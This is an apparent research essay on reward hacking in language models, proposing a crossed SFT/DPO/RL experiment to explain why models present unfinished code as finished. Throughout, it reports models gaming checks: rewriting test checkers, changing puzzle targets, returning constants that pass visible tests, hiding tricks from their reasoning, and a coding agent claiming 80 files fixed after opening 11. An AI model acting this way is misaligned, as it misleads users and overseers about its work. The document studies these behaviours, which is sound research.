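To check whether the cheating examples were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles. Since the rest of the SFT data stayed the same, this is good evidence that about 190 examples led the original model to cheat almost always instead of solving the puzzles.

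### How many examples does it take?

Khalifa and colleagues also tested three small models, using sets of 2,000 SFT examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. The table shows roughly how often each model ended up cheating during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% contamination | 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

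Llama-3.2-3B reached about the same rate every time, but it got there sooner with more contamination.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the contamination ratio is the cause, since every set was the same size. However, the number of cheating examples rises along with the ratio, from 100 to 200 to 400, so these three sets can't show which of the two matters. (The original data had only about 190 cheating examples, so the 20% set must contain repeats or examples from elsewhere.)

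Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the full set, which had about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but about 80% of the time after training on a smaller set with only 100 among 2,000. The number of cheating examples therefore wasn't the deciding factor. Either their share mattered more, or the thousands of extra honest solutions made the model good enough at the puzzles that it had less to gain from cheating.

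SFT seems to affect how a model cheats as well as how often. When Qwen2.5-7B, trained on o4-mini's examples, cheated, it rewrote the checker more than 99.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never touched the checker and always changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so their training may not explain the whole contrast. But o4-mini had also cheated by tampering with the checker, so imitation is a likely explanation for the larger model's method. Similarly, if a model's stubs closely resemble those in its SFT examples, and another model trained without those examples writes a different kind, the examples are a likely source.

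### Dividing the credit between two stages

The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit into a two-by-two table:

| Cheating rate | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Contaminated SFT | Near 0 | 96% |

A published lineage would contain only one of these rows. Subtracting along the bottom row attributes all 96 points to reinforcement learning and none to SFT. But in the top row, the same reinforcement learning added almost nothing after clean SFT. The cheating needed both the examples and the loophole, so it makes little sense to divide the 96 points between them.

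The interaction term measures how much the effect of one stage depends on the other. Let *m* be the cheating rate, with a first subscript of 1 if the SFT data was contaminated and a second subscript of 1 if the model has been through reinforcement learning:

interaction = (*m*₁₁ − *m*₁₀) − (*m*₀₁ − *m*₀₀)

The first bracket is the change during reinforcement learning after contaminated SFT, and the second is the same change after clean SFT. For Qwen2.5-7B, the interaction is about 96 points.

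Most cases will probably be less extreme. Suppose researchers measured how often a model writes concealed stubs and got these results (the numbers are illustrative):

| Concealed stubs | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean SFT | 2% | 10% |
| Contaminated SFT | 5% | 60% |

Reinforcement learning adds 55 percentage points after contaminated SFT and 8 after clean SFT, so the interaction is 47 points. The total rise from 2% to 60% is made up of 3 points from the contaminated examples alone, 8 from reinforcement learning alone, and 47 from their interaction. Someone who tested only the contaminated lineage would attribute all 55 points to reinforcement learning.

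Two stages can show a large interaction even when the later stage has the same effect whatever the earlier one did. Suppose reinforcement learning always multiplies the odds of a stub by 1,000. A model that starts with stubs in 0.01% of its answers ends at about 9%, and one that starts at 1% ends at about 91%. The interaction is about 81 percentage points if the researcher measures the rate of stubs, but zero if they measure the logarithm of the odds.

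In that example, contaminated SFT sets the starting rate and selection then raises it. The Countdown results could have arisen the same way, but checking this would require precise estimates of how often the models cheated before reinforcement learning, and "near zero" could mean 0.01% or 1%. The rate itself is still the better measure of how much a user will be affected.

An earlier stage can also suppress a behaviour that the later one would bring out. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, but on about 19% after SFT on the set with 5% contamination. The 1,900 honest solutions in that set apparently discouraged cheating more than the 100 others encouraged it.

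The interaction also depends on how long the second stage lasts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 reinforcement learning runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters trained on programming problems with loopholes. It records the first step in each run at which at least half of the attempts cheated. Models that cheated more often at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point than models that cheated less. The step also varied widely for the same starting model, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. An experiment could therefore find no interaction after 100 steps but a large one after 500.

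Chance had a large effect too. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of one recipe to estimate the median time to widespread cheating in five others, the average error was about 24%. They reduced the error to 11% with a simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, that tracks how rewarded behaviour on one problem spreads to others.

A fix at the later stage could also work. Khalifa and colleagues kept the contaminated SFT for Qwen2.5-7B but reduced the reward whenever they detected cheating. Cheating fell below 20%, while the share of puzzles the model solved kept rising. Prompts that banned cheating suppressed it faster, but with the strictest prompt the model stopped solving any puzzles.

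Another method included an instruction during training that allowed the model to exploit the loophole. The model then cheated almost every time it was given that instruction and almost never without it. A behaviour can therefore stay hidden even after the last stage of training, until a particular prompt brings it out.

### Knowing a trick without using it

A model could also learn a behaviour from text that only describes it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat in those environments and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Neither the model's weights nor the environments are public.

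Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained the 7B and 32B OLMo 3 base models on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts. These described three tricks that make a test system report success for a program that doesn't solve the task. The models then went through SFT on 100,000 ordinary examples, followed by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems where all three tricks worked. The prompts in this last stage did not mention the tricks.

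The researchers first tested the models before reinforcement learning. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned one of the specific tricks in 25–30% of their answers, compared with 0–7% for models that had not seen the documents. But on programming problems where the tricks would have worked, the document-trained models used them extremely rarely, and the comparison models never did.

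Both OLMo models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, in each of two runs. If we only compared the models before and after each stage, we would again attribute nearly all of the cheating to the last stage.

This experiment is weaker evidence of an interaction than the Countdown results. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with ones that went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. The comparison shows what the loopholes contributed, but not whether the models would have found the tricks without the documents.

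Some indirect evidence suggests that they might not have. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) put four other models through a similar sequence of documents, clean SFT and 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All four learned to cheat, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had resisted in the Countdown experiment. The researchers then showed code written by two of these models to other models, some of which copied the tricks in more than 70% of their own programs. When the code came from models trained with only the documents or only the reinforcement learning, copying was close to zero, probably because those models had written few tricks that others could copy.

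The tasks may explain why Llama-3.1-8B behaved differently in the two studies. Hu and colleagues used a hard subset of programming-contest problems, where honest attempts seldom earn a reward, while many models could learn to solve the Countdown puzzles in the other study. The studies also differed in the tricks available and in how the models learned about them.

The same pattern appears with a harmless skill. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew everything the models had seen. Each problem used one of two settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and one setting was common in pretraining while the other was rare. In pretraining, the rare setting appeared only in very short problems, while reinforcement learning used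 both settings equally and included much longer problems. When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve problems in that setting during reinforcement learning. At 1%, they learned to solve even those that took 20 arithmetic operations.

The similarity between 1% and the 1.2% in the Countdown data doesn't make 1% a general threshold. The tasks and models had little in common, and in the Countdown experiment Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more when the share was 5%.

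*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from experiments like this one that developers should choose midtraining data for the skills that reinforcement learning can later build on, not only for its immediate effect on test scores. Unwanted behaviours could be introduced in the same way. Midtraining data with a small share of concealed stubs might look harmless on every test of the base model and still affect which behaviours weak tests reward during later reinforcement learning.

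### The same exploits in different model families

Golechha and colleagues also trained two of OpenAI's open reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, on the documents. Neither learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, but both did when the prompt also described the tricks, so they were able to carry them out.

This may have more to do with the order of training than with the model family. OLMo 3 was trained on the documents as a base model, before SFT and reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS was trained on them after OpenAI had post-trained it, which could have made the documents less likely to affect its behaviour.

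*Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports a clearer difference between model families, this time GPT-OSS and Qwen3. The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without such a request, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. The two models had learned to find new exploits about equally well, but only GPT-OSS had become much more likely to use them unasked.

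EleutherAI had earlier tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The group suspects that both findings arise because Qwen3's inclination to cheat changes slowly. Qwen3-8B also did not readily cheat in the Countdown experiment when it went straight to reinforcement learning, but it cheated in most attempts after SFT on o4-mini's examples. Those examples showed the same trick that worked later, whereas in EleutherAI's test the model had to extend a general inclination to cheat to exploits that were not in its training examples.

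GPT-OSS also doesn't need documents or examples to learn to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov applied reinforcement learning to two open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, without telling them about any exploits. They introduced a wide variety of coding tasks with loopholes in an order meant to help the models discover ways to cheat. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks. By contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover cheating without documents or hints.

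These results show that reinforcement learning can bring out a behaviour that nobody deliberately planted, but not that it created the behaviour. Both models had already been through extensive training by their developers, and Kimi, which cheated less at the start, was also harder to train. GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat in one study but not in another, so it is also difficult to call any model family resistant. The tasks and earlier training seem to matter at least as much as the family.

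### Is open cheating a fair stand-in for quiet incompleteness?

Much of the cheating in the Countdown experiment was easy to see. In one Qwen2.5-7B example, the rewritten checker has a comment stating that it accepts every answer, and the empty answer is labeled as a placeholder. Anyone who opened the files would know that the model had not solved the puzzle, so this output includes a disclosure. A Qwen2.5-3B example is closer to confident incompleteness. The model changed the target from 57 to 175 and returned a correct expression for 175, and nothing in the code tells the user about the change. Khalifa and colleagues did not count how many cheating answers included a warning, so the 96% does not measure how often confident incompleteness occurred.

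Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their task covers only open cheating within a single reply, not cheating that a model hides over a long piece of work. They also note that some systems don't let the model see or edit the tests, which would rule out these methods.

The experiment also tested whether cheating carried over to HumanEval, where the cheating was more like writing stubs. The models saw up to three tests for each function and were told that only passing them would be rewarded. Another model, whose judgments agreed moderately to substantially with people's, then checked for programs that copied expected answers or returned a constant. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B to 38% after SFT and reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after SFT and 17% after reinforcement learning.

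One of these programs was supposed to find a number's largest divisor smaller than itself. The expected answer in both visible tests was 1, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote a function that returned 1 for every input. This is the same kind of stub as `return True`, though the model's reinforcement learning had involved only number puzzles. The code also included a comment saying that the function had been overridden to pass the test. The HumanEval results therefore suggest that cheating in one task can make stubs more common in another, but not that the model will hide them.

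Another difference is that rewriting the checker works on every puzzle, while a stub that returns a constant passes the tests for only some functions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this difference in a very small model that learned to multiply single digits. Their verifier accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. In some runs, each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. In others, groups of problems shared one, and in the most extreme case all 64 did. The verifier's overall false-positive rate was the same in every case.

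Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, the average was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 problems shared one. One of the ten shared-answer runs ended at 56% and raised that 16% average; the median was 11%. At three times the learning rate, however, the wrong share rose in all ten shared-answer runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

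The reason is that a model uses the same weights for every problem. Let *u* be the share of problems whose verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, and let *V* be the average reward. If the advantage is the reward minus the average, as in a simple form of GRPO, the wrong answer gets 1 − *V* where the verifier accepts it and −*V* where it doesn't. If the model gives that answer equally often on every problem, and each problem affects the others equally, the average push is:

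*u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V* = *u* − *V*

Suppose a stub passes the tests for 20% of tasks. On average, training makes the stub more likely while the model passes fewer than 20% of its attempts, and less likely once the model passes more. A trick that always works, such as rewriting the Countdown checker, has a *u* of 1, so training keeps making it more likely until the model passes every time. Li and colleagues caution that real training departs from these assumptions and that the formula can't predict where a run will end. They hypothesise that this effect explains why earlier studies disagree. It would fit Zhang's finding that mistakes tied to single tasks did not become more common under leaky tests.

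If they are right, the Countdown experiment probably exaggerates how quickly weak tests would spread a stub like `return True`, which works on few tasks. But the model could instead learn to return whatever the visible tests expect, which works on nearly all tasks with visible tests. If planted, that habit could spread as easily as rewriting the checker, even though each program would look different.

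Some of the experiments also suggest that models can leave cheating unmentioned without any reward for hiding it. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasoning that came with confirmed cheating. The reasoning left out the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Golechha and colleagues saw OLMo models work on an honest solution in their reasoning and then submit a trick. In one pair of runs with the 7B model, this happened more often in the run with the stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. These figures can't be used as concealment rates, though, because the reasoning is separate from the code and message a user receives.

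## What experiment would separate the three explanations?

No published study has tested all three explanations on confident incompleteness itself. The experiment proposed here would do so in two parts. Researchers would first measure existing checkpoints to find the stage at which the behaviour appears in a real model. They would then train new models from a single base model to find out which stages can cause it.

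### Measuring the published checkpoints

The first part of the experiment needs no training because it would use six existing OLMo 3 7B checkpoints. Base, Think-SFT, Instruct-SFT, Instruct-DPO and Instruct form one lineage, and RL-Zero-Code branches off from Base. Each checkpoint would attempt the same ordinary and impossible tasks in the code-only format, and the tuned checkpoints would also attempt them in their usual format.

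If concealment barely changed until Instruct-DPO and then jumped, preference tuning would be the most likely cause. But concealment may well rise at two or three stages, and even a clean jump at one stage wouldn't show whether that stage would have the same effect on a model that had been trained differently before it.

### Eight arms from one base model

The second part takes the OLMo 3 7B base model through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on code. Each stage has a standard version and an altered one:

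| Stage | Standard | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Complete programs | Undisclosed stubs replace 5% of the programs |
| DPO | A coin toss decides whether the stub with a warning or the one without is preferred | The stub without a warning is always preferred |
| Reinforcement learning | Full tests | Thin tests, taken from the full set |

Crossing the three choices gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or arms. The arm with three standard stages is the control.

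The alterations should be mild. If 50% stubs in the SFT data made the model leave nearly everything unfinished, thin tests could not make it any worse, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the tests had no effect. Similarly, a model whose SFT examples never contain a warning may conceal almost every gap, which leaves no room for preference tuning to raise the concealment rate. Both versions of the SFT data should therefore include the same number of honest partial answers, enough to keep the control's concealment rate near the middle.

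The next table gives the predictions. "Unfinished" means the arm should leave ordinary tasks unfinished more often than the control, and "concealed" means it should conceal a larger share of its gaps on impossible tasks. A dash means no change.

| Altered stages | Data | Preferences | Tests | Data + preferences | Data + tests | Preferences + tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | – |
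| SFT | Both | – | – | Unfinished | – | – |
| DPO | – | Concealed | – | Concealed | – | Concealed |
| RL | – | – | Both | – | – | Unfinished |
| SFT, DPO | Both | Concealed | – | Both | – | Concealed |
| SFT, RL | Both | – | Both | Unfinished | Both | Unfinished |
| DPO, RL | – | Concealed | Both | Concealed | – | Both |
| All three | Both | Concealed | Both | Both | Both | Both |

If training data alone is enough, the model learns both to write stubs and to leave them undisclosed by copying the undisclosed stubs in that data. Preference pairs that differ only in a warning should change only how often the model warns. Thin tests reward a stub that returns a constant but not one that raises an error, so they could make both habits more common.

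The combinations work in different ways. In "data + preferences", the SFT examples teach the model to leave work undone, and the pairs teach it to drop its warnings. "Preferences + tests" is similar, except that thin tests produce the stubs. "Data + tests" is an interaction like the one in the Countdown experiment: neither alteration does much without the other. (If all three were necessary, only the last arm would change.)

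Five of the six explanations make the same prediction for the last row. A developer whose SFT data has some undisclosed stubs, whose judge likes polish and whose tests are thin is in that row. Studying that developer's final model therefore can't separate those five explanations, but the other rows can.

Real results won't match the table as neatly. For example, stubs in the SFT data might raise the unfinished share by 4 percentage points under full tests and by 20 under thin ones, which would support both the data explanation and the interaction. In that case, the sizes of the effects matter more than which column fits best.

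### Results that would refute an explanation

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute an explanation, because the study may have been too small to detect the effect. The researchers should choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 percentage points, and treat an explanation as refuted only if the confidence interval excludes an effect that large.

For the SFT version of the data explanation, this would mean that the four arms with stubs differ from their counterparts by less than 5 points on both measures. That result would not rule out the pretraining version, because every arm starts from the same pretrained model. The first part of the study could test the pretraining version. If the OLMo 3 base model almost never wrote a concealed stub, even though many functions in its training data were concealed stubs, then imitating public code would be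 a poor explanation.

The preference explanation would fail if models trained on polish-favouring pairs concealed no more than models trained on coin-toss labels. If the pairs did raise concealment in the new models, but the published lineage showed no rise between Instruct-SFT and Instruct-DPO, then preference tuning would be able to cause the behaviour but would not have done so in OLMo 3.

The tests explanation would fail if training with thin tests led to no more unfinished work than training with full tests. Among the published models, it would be evidence against this explanation if RL-Zero-Code wrote no more concealed stubs than Base.

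All of these refutations assume that the alteration took effect. After SFT, the researchers should check that training on stubs raised the probability of prewritten stubs. After DPO, they should check that the model favours the unlabelled stub in pairs it has not seen. During reinforcement learning, they should count how many stubs the thin tests accepted. If that number is close to zero, the run has not tested the explanation.

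### How many answers does each arm need?

Suppose the control leaves 10% of its answers unfinished and an altered arm leaves 15%. The usual formula for the number of independent answers per arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.15, the result is 7.85 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680.

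Answers to the same task are correlated, since a model that leaves a task unfinished once will often do so again. With *m* answers per task and a correlation of ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Four answers per task and a correlation of 0.5 give a factor of 2.5, so each arm needs about 1,700 answers, spread over about 430 tasks. Ten answers per task would reduce the number of tasks only to about 375 but would require more than 3,700 answers. Even with unlimited answers per task, the study would need about 340 tasks.

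The estimate of 680 is slightly too high if every arm attempts the same tasks, because an unusually hard task then affects both sides of each comparison. But the study makes six main comparisons (three alterations, each with two measures), and dividing the 5% significance threshold among them to limit false alarms raises the estimate to about 1,050.

Measuring concealment takes fewer answers on impossible tasks, because every answer has a gap. Detecting a rise in the concealment rate from 40% to 50% takes about 385 independent answers. A model that leaves 10% of ordinary tasks unfinished would have to write ten times as many answers to produce the same number of gaps.

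Crossing the alterations also reduces the number of answers needed. To measure the effect of thin tests, researchers compare the four arms that had them with the four that didn't, so they use every answer in the study. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many answers as detecting a main effect of the same size, because each of the differences it compares is based on fewer answers.

### Why one training run per arm is not enough

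The calculation so far treats each arm as a single model. But two training runs with the same settings can produce different models, because the random seed affects the order of the problems and which attempts the model samples. Collecting more answers from one model measures that model more precisely, but doesn't show how another run would have turned out.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example. The paper is mainly about a detector that reads a model's internal activations to spot cheating, but it also includes an experiment that trained Qwen3.5-4B on short Python problems where cheating was easy. The prompt showed one test, the reward depended mostly on passing that test, and the other tests were hidden. The experiment used ten seeds in each of two settings.

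The settings differed in λ, the weight of a penalty. A detector gave each answer a score ψ, its estimate of the probability that the answer was a cheat, and the model received its ordinary reward minus λψ. With λ at 0 there was no penalty, and with λ at 10 an answer that the detector was sure about lost 10 points, far more than the 1 point it could earn by passing the test. The effect of chance is therefore visible only within a column of this table, where all ten runs had the same λ:

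| After 120 steps | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 2 |
| Collapsed | 2 | 1 |
| "Alive and honest" | 1 | 7 |

A run counted as collapsed if it passed the visible test on fewer than 5% of 60 new problems. It counted as hacking if its pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 points higher than its pass rate on all the tests. Every other run was labeled "alive and honest" based only on its scores, and Jiang and colleagues say they are not claiming that the code was honest. The only run without a penalty to get this label passed the visible test on five problems but did not pass all the tests on any problem.

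In either column, two runs picked at random would have different end states about half the time (23 of the 45 possible pairs). A researcher with one run per setting could easily have concluded that the penalty caused hacking. Even ten runs per setting are not many. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, a difference as large as 7 versus 2 hacking runs would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

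An average can change as more seeds are added. The same work also tested a larger model with a weaker penalty (λ = 2). In these runs, the detector read the model's activations after the researchers had added a question about its honesty and the fixed answer "Yes". Cheating made up an average of 2.8% of passing programs over four seeds, but 15.5% over eight. If the eight include the first four, the other four must have averaged about 28%.

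The spread between runs determines how to divide a budget between seeds and answers. If runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of *s* and each supplies *n* independent answers, the average of *R* runs has a variance of:

[*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] / *R*

More answers shrink only the second term. Suppose *s* is 5 percentage points. With 680 independent answers from each run, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 17 runs on each side of the comparison. Each side has four arms, so five runs per arm would be enough, or 40 final models in total. With a quarter as many answers (170 per run), it takes about 20 runs on each side, which is still five per arm. Using only one seed per arm would leave four runs on each side, too few to detect the rise reliably.

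Five percentage points may be optimistic. Among the ten runs with λ at 10, the share of problems on which the model passed every test ranged from 0% to 45%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Testing only 60 problems would account for a standard deviation of about 6 points, so most of the spread came from training. If the rate of unfinished code varied that much between runs, five runs per arm could detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

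Some settings are less erratic. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two models rewrite the tests during reinforcement learning and saw the same sequence of events with all five seeds for each model. A pilot should therefore run the control and the thin-test arm with several seeds each and use the measured spread to set the number of runs in the full experiment.

Researchers can reduce the number of training runs by sharing the early stages. One set of eight arms needs two SFT runs, which branch into four DPO runs and then eight reinforcement learning runs, for a total of 14 instead of 24. Five sets take 70 runs. However, four arms then share each SFT run and its random variation, so the estimated effect of stubs in the SFT data is based on five pairs of SFT runs rather than 20 independent models per side. This matters little if most of the variation arises in reinforcement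 learning, as it must have in the ten-seed experiment, where every run began from the same model.

### Which model to start from

Many popular open models have already been through reinforcement learning, and starting from one would confound the test of weak verifiers. If its developer used thin tests, the model might already write stubs, so the arm with full tests would not be a clean comparison. If the developer used strict tests, the model might rarely write stubs, and thin tests could look harmless because there were few stubs to reward. Outsiders usually can't check which kind of tests the developer used.

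Wu and Tang chose Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct because they regard both as belonging to the last generation before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became standard. They argue that any hacking must therefore emerge from their own training and not from earlier optimisation.

Wu and Tang's results only partly support that. They trained the models on LeetCode programming problems and gave them access to the function that runs the tests, without suggesting that they use it. At the first step, before training had changed anything, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many of their attempts. These rewrites mostly failed because the models' own programs couldn't pass the new tests. After about ten steps the models went back to honest attempts, and after about 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always succeeded.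 Reinforcement learning made the cheating effective, but the models were already inclined to rewrite tests before it began. That inclination may have come from pretraining, SFT or preference tuning, and the developers have not published enough data from those stages for anyone to find out.

Wu and Tang also ran the experiment on two Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. These models ended up hacking on 79% and 75% of test problems, compared with 79% for Llama and nearly 100% for Phi. Earlier reinforcement learning evidently doesn't prevent this kind of hacking. But the comparison can't show what that training changed, because nobody has an otherwise identical Qwen3 without it.

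The experiment uses OLMo 3 7B because a base model with public data is a better starting point than an instruction-tuned one. However, its midtraining data included instructions and reasoning traces. If models trained by reinforcement learning generated some of these, OLMo could have learned their habits by imitation. Repeating the control and the thin-test arm from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining would test for that.

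The starting model's skill also matters, because models are more likely to cheat when honest solutions earn little reward. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting the tests, but Llama did. When they limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, both models went back to cheating sooner.

This could confound the crossed design. If stubs in the SFT data made the model worse at programming, it would earn less reward for working code, and training against thin tests might make stubs more common for that reason alone. The result would look as if that training had strengthened a habit learned in SFT. Researchers should compare how many tasks the models solve just after SFT. If the solve rates differ, they could add an arm in which ordinary conversations replace the same 5% of programs that the stubs replaced.

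### A treated model and its twin

Taking matched models through an entire open pipeline is a large undertaking, but Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) have done it with OLMo 2 1B. Their paper, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tests whether anyone can tell from a model that it trained on a particular document. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose which document in each pair the model would see.

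They then repeated the official midtraining stage from the released checkpoint that precedes it, with the same settings and data order. The only planned difference was that the chosen documents replaced 0.2% of the text chunks. The Allen Institute's own run with the same seed served as the control. After midtraining, they took both models through the official SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages, again with identical data and seeds.

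| Stage | Data | Training | A100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens | 23,852 updates | 16 |
| SFT | 861,812 examples | 13,466 updates | 8 |
| DPO | 371,767 pairs | 2,905 updates | 8 |
| RLVR, maths and instruction following | 29,689 prompts | 2,604 steps | 16 |
| RLVR, maths only | 7,499 prompts | 2,604 steps | 16 |

Training on a document once raised its average log-probability per token by 0.0221 more than that of its matched control. About 70% of that difference remained after SFT, 90% after DPO and 89% at the point in reinforcement learning that corresponds to the released Instruct model. A small change to the data can therefore have an effect that lasts through every later stage, and a matched control makes that effect measurable.

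This shows that the procedure is feasible on 16 GPUs with a model of this size, but not that it would work for stubs, because the reinforcement learning included no code, the alteration came in midtraining, and there was only one treated run. Chance had little effect on what Banaei and colleagues measured. On text that neither model had trained on in this stage, two official runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average. But the probability of a fixed text seems to vary much less across seeds than the outcome of reinforcement learning, so their single run doesn't justify using one seed here.

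They post-trained the control themselves instead of using the published Instruct model, so that both models went through the same software on the same machines. The crossed study should likewise train its own control rather than use a published OLMo 3 model.

Banaei and colleagues also found that training on some arXiv papers raised the probability of other arXiv papers the model had never seen by 0.0421, more than the 0.0232 that an inserted arXiv paper gained over its partner. This spread was a problem for them because it could make an unseen paper look like a training document, but in a study of stubs it is the effect to measure. A model might return `True` for the IBAN request only because it memorised that exact answer in training. The test tasks should therefore contain none of the requests used in training, so that a stub shows a learned habit.

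Banaei and colleagues kept the token counts equal by substituting documents instead of adding them, and filled any leftover space with the original text. Replacing programs with stubs also requires filler, because the stubs are shorter. If 1,000 stubs are each 100 tokens shorter, the altered SFT set loses 100,000 tokens, which researchers could replace with ordinary conversations unrelated to code. The DPO versions match automatically, since they contain the same answers with different labels. In reinforcement learning, the arms should have the same problems, number of attempts and number of updates, but their token counts should be allowed to differ. Thin tests may well lead to shorter programs, and forcing the lengths to match would hide part of the tests' effect.

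### What to fix in advance

The experiment has two measures, eight arms and several checkpoints in each run, so the researchers should preregister their analysis. The plan should specify the six main comparisons, the interaction between SFT stubs and thin tests, the definition of a stub and the smallest effect that matters. They can report any other analysis as exploratory. They should also hide which arm produced each answer from the people and models that judge it.

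The plan should also fix the step at which training ends. In Wu and Tang's experiment, test rewriting was declining at step 20 but had taken over by step 50. Measuring at regular intervals is useful, but only one step, chosen in advance, should decide the main result.

The experiment also needs a rule for collapsed runs. When Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for longer, one run produced an empty solution file in all 60 of its test attempts at step 120 but in only 17% at step 240. An empty file is unfinished code, but nobody would mistake it for a finished program, so counting it as concealed would be misleading. Dropping such runs would be worse, because an alteration to training might itself make collapse more likely. The safest rule is to keep every run, report empty answers separately, and repeat the analysis without the collapsed runs.

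### Cheaper versions

The standard way to shrink a crossed design is to run half of the arms, but that is risky here. Half designs work when interactions are small, and the Countdown results give good reason to expect a large one. Suppose the researchers keep the control and the three arms with two alterations each, and that SFT stubs and thin tests together raise the unfinished share by 40 points, while nothing else has any effect. Only the arm with both stubs and thin tests would change. The usual averages would then show an effect of +20 points for stubs, +20 for thin tests and -20 for polish-favouring pairs, although the pairs do nothing. In the other half of the design, all three alterations would show an effect of +20.

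A better way to reduce the number of runs is to cross only the SFT stubs with the tests and leave out the preference stage. This takes four arms and keeps the interaction with the most evidence behind it. Researchers could test the preference pairs separately by running DPO on the clean SFT checkpoint and measuring concealment right after. They would avoid reinforcement learning runs for those models, but would not learn whether reinforcement learning with thin tests reverses DPO's effect or adds to it.

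Training fewer parameters can also make it practical to run more seeds. Jiang and colleagues trained only small matrices added to their 8-billion-parameter model, and a run of 120 steps took about three and a half hours. But each step used just eight attempts at one problem, or 960 in the whole run, which is too few for each problem to come up dozens of times. A pilot on OLMo 2 1B would need even less compute and could reuse the settings that Banaei and colleagues list. But a model this small may solve so few problems that thin tests look worse than they would for a more capable model.

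## Do results from small open models hold for large coding agents?

Most of the controlled training runs relevant to why models present unfinished code as finished used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on short functions or puzzles. Complaints about this behavior mainly concern commercial agents that work for hours on whole projects. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, reports one such complaint from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

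Anthropic keeps Claude's checkpoints private, so outsiders can't find the training stage where this began. The cause may lie outside training. Nolan also describes an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions by Stella Laurenzo, a director at AMD, who concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Users see only the whole product, so they can't tell a change in the weights from a change in the software around the model.

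### Files that agents never opened

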